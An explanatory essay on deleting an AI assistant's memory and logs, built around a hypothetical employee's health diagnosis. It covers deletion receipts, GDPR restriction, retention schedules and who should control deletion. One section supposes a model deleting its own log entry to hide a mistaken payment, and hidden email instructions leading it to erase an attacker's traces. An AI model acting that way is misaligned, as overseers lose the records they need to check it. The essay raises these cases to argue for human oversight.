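A deletion receipt records that something was removed, when, and under which rule. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* describes a basic version: when a company deletes an employee's chat through its compliance tools, it receives a confirmation with the chat's identifier. If the employee deletes the chat, compliance staff still see it listed with the time of deletion but can't read it. If the company's retention schedule deletes it, Anthropic adds no deletion entry to the activity log, so a company that wanted to prove it was following its schedule would have to keep its own record.

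A deletion receipt is reliable only if the data has actually been deleted. Ameur and colleagues found deleted text still in mem0's files, so a receipt from mem0 would have been misleading. They argue that destroying the encryption keys is better than issuing a receipt, because the operator can then show that no remaining key opens the record. Even so, their own system reveals that a record existed, how large it was, when it was created and how many other records came from it.

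In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) examined whether deleting an exchange leaves memory as it would be if the exchange had never been stored. Ramesh attached a special memory to small open models and removed one exchange at a time. The edited memory closely matched an independent recalculation without the deleted entries, so the procedure had worked as intended. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, partly because the exchange may already have influenced the remaining entries.

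Receipts can also help an assistant avoid saving deleted information again, which matters here because Daniel's email is still in the mailbox. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes a filter that stores a keyed digest of a deleted fact and checks new notes against it. The filter recognises only the exact wording, so it could block "Daniel: cancer" and let "Daniel: chemotherapy" through. Replacing a deleted summary with a plain marker seems fairly safe, since *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that this prevented leaks just as well as removing the summary completely.

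### Restriction under Article 18

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, Daniel can require a controller to keep data about him without using them. He can do this in four situations:

- He disputes the accuracy of the data, and the controller needs time to check.
- The processing is unlawful, but he prefers restriction to erasure.
- The controller no longer needs the data, but he needs them for a legal claim.
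- He has objected to the processing, and the controller is still considering whether its reasons outweigh his.

While the restriction is in place, the controller can still store the data. It may use the data in other ways only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

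Suppose Daniel loses a project and finds out that Ruth's assistant had loaded the note about his illness before recommending someone else. If the employer promptly erased the note, it would also destroy some of his best evidence. Restriction works much like a lawyer sequestering a privileged document, except that Daniel can ask for it himself. AEPD says that controls on an agent's memory should make restriction possible, among other things.

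The employer would need to move the note somewhere the assistant doesn't load from, not just tell the model to ignore it. Article 18 also doesn't let the employer choose restriction when Daniel is entitled to erasure and wants it. As before, he would first have to find out about the note.

### The designs applied to Daniel's diagnosis

The table covers only the copies the agent made. Under any of these designs, a court could still order Ruth's employer to produce Daniel's original email.

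| | Can the assistant still use the diagnosis? | Can an employee read it? | Can a court obtain it? | Can Daniel verify its removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | No, if its own memory is empty | Yes, compliance staff can until the log expires | Yes, until the log expires | No |
| Log without content | No | Not in the log, though it identifies the email | Not from the log | No, though it could help an auditor confirm that the agent saved nothing |
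| Sealed record | No | Only with the key | Yes, if it can compel the people who hold the key | No, though he might see a request to open it |
| Deletion receipt | No, if the deletion reached every copy | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition | Partly, if someone gives him the receipt and he trusts it |
| Restriction under Article 18 | No, if the software enforces the restriction | Only for the permitted purposes | Yes | No, because the data remain |

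For an ordinary invoice search, a log without content protects Daniel best and is enough to answer most questions Ruth's manager might ask. Sealing makes more sense when the agent can do serious harm, because investigators may need to know what it had read.

### Who should decide what to delete?

The model has just read Daniel's message, so it can judge whether a note would be useful. But the log exists partly to check the model. A model that had paid the wrong amount might delete the log entry to hide its mistake, or simply because someone asked it to tidy up. Hidden instructions in an email could also lead it to erase an attacker's traces.

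Letting the model decline to save a note is much less dangerous, because a separate log still has an entry for the message it opened. So the model can reasonably help decide what stays out of its memory, but it shouldn't be able to delete anything from the log. The AEPD lists permanent deletion among the irreversible actions that may need human approval.

Ruth has a better claim to decide. It is her assistant, she knows Daniel, and people will confide less if others can overrule their deletions. But she could delete the record of a payment that her employer has to explain. A manager who had used an assistant to draft threats to an employee would have a strong reason to delete the chat.

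Current products settle this in different ways, which Ruth can hardly be expected to know when she asks for an invoice. If she deletes an ordinary chat on Claude's Enterprise plan, her employer can no longer retrieve it from Anthropic, even if the employer's policy was to keep it longer. Microsoft keeps its hidden copy for as long as the employer has chosen. For Claude's agents, the rule depends on where the agent runs. Users can normally delete transcripts of cloud sessions, and the deleted sessions then disappear from the employer's list. Transcripts of sessions on users' own computers last for six years, unless the employer has set another period.

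Ruth's employer is usually the data controller, and it knows about lawsuits and requests from other people that she may never hear of, but it could also be the defendant. Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* explains how administrators can lift holds, delete Copilot data and then restore the holds, with no visible change for the user. A company might need this to remove a password that had spread by mistake, but it could also use it to remove a chat about Daniel's illness before his lawyer asked for it.

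Dividing the power makes this harder. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's security controls cover both separation of duties and protection of audit records from unauthorised deletion. Anthropic gives separate permissions for reading and deleting chats, and it logs every use of its compliance tools. A company could also require approval from a second person outside the department involved.

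A fixed schedule deletes embarrassing and helpful records at the same age, and nobody has to read Daniel's news to decide what happens to it. But it also deletes records that matter. A 30-day limit would have removed most of the months of conversations at issue in the Raine case. Somebody also has to set the schedule, and Anthropic says the default on Claude's Enterprise plan is to keep data indefinitely.

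An administrator can also misuse a retention schedule. Shortening the retention period for agent transcripts on employees' computers immediately makes the older ones unavailable, and lengthening it again doesn't restore those that have expired. Anthropic's activity log records changes to the retention policy, so an investigator could at least find out that the period was shortened.

Ruth should probably control the assistant's memory, and log records should probably be deleted on a schedule. Her employer could keep particular records longer if it had a specific reason, but nobody should be able to delete one early without a second person's approval. Daniel has no part in these decisions, so the employer should also treat a request from him as a reason to delete or restrict a record.

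### Conflicts that no design removes

A log that people can read is still a copy of the information. Encryption and access rules reduce the number of people who can read it, but anyone who gets the same access as an investigator can also find out why the agent passed Daniel over. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for people and agents working together, recommends that companies avoid putting unnecessary personal data in permanent logs, but acknowledges that the standard doesn't fully solve the problem of confidentiality.

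Daniel will recognise a receipt only if it describes what was deleted. "Health note about Daniel, deleted on 3 February" would reassure him, but anyone else who read it would learn that he had been ill. "One item deleted under rule 7" protects his privacy, but he couldn't tell whether the item was about him. The company could send him the detailed version privately and keep the vague one, though it would first have to tell him that there had been a note.

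A legal hold overrides a promise to delete. While a hold applies to Ruth's mailbox, Microsoft stops permanently deleting the hidden copies of her chats. Anthropic's compliance tools can't return a chat that she has deleted, so the company tells employers who must preserve such chats to export them to their own archives beforehand. Her delete button doesn't remove the exported copy. An employer that routinely destroyed the text or its key before the hold has nothing left to preserve, but one that does so after the hold begins may be destroying evidence. A company can therefore honestly promise only to delete Daniel's news by a certain date unless the law requires the company to keep it.
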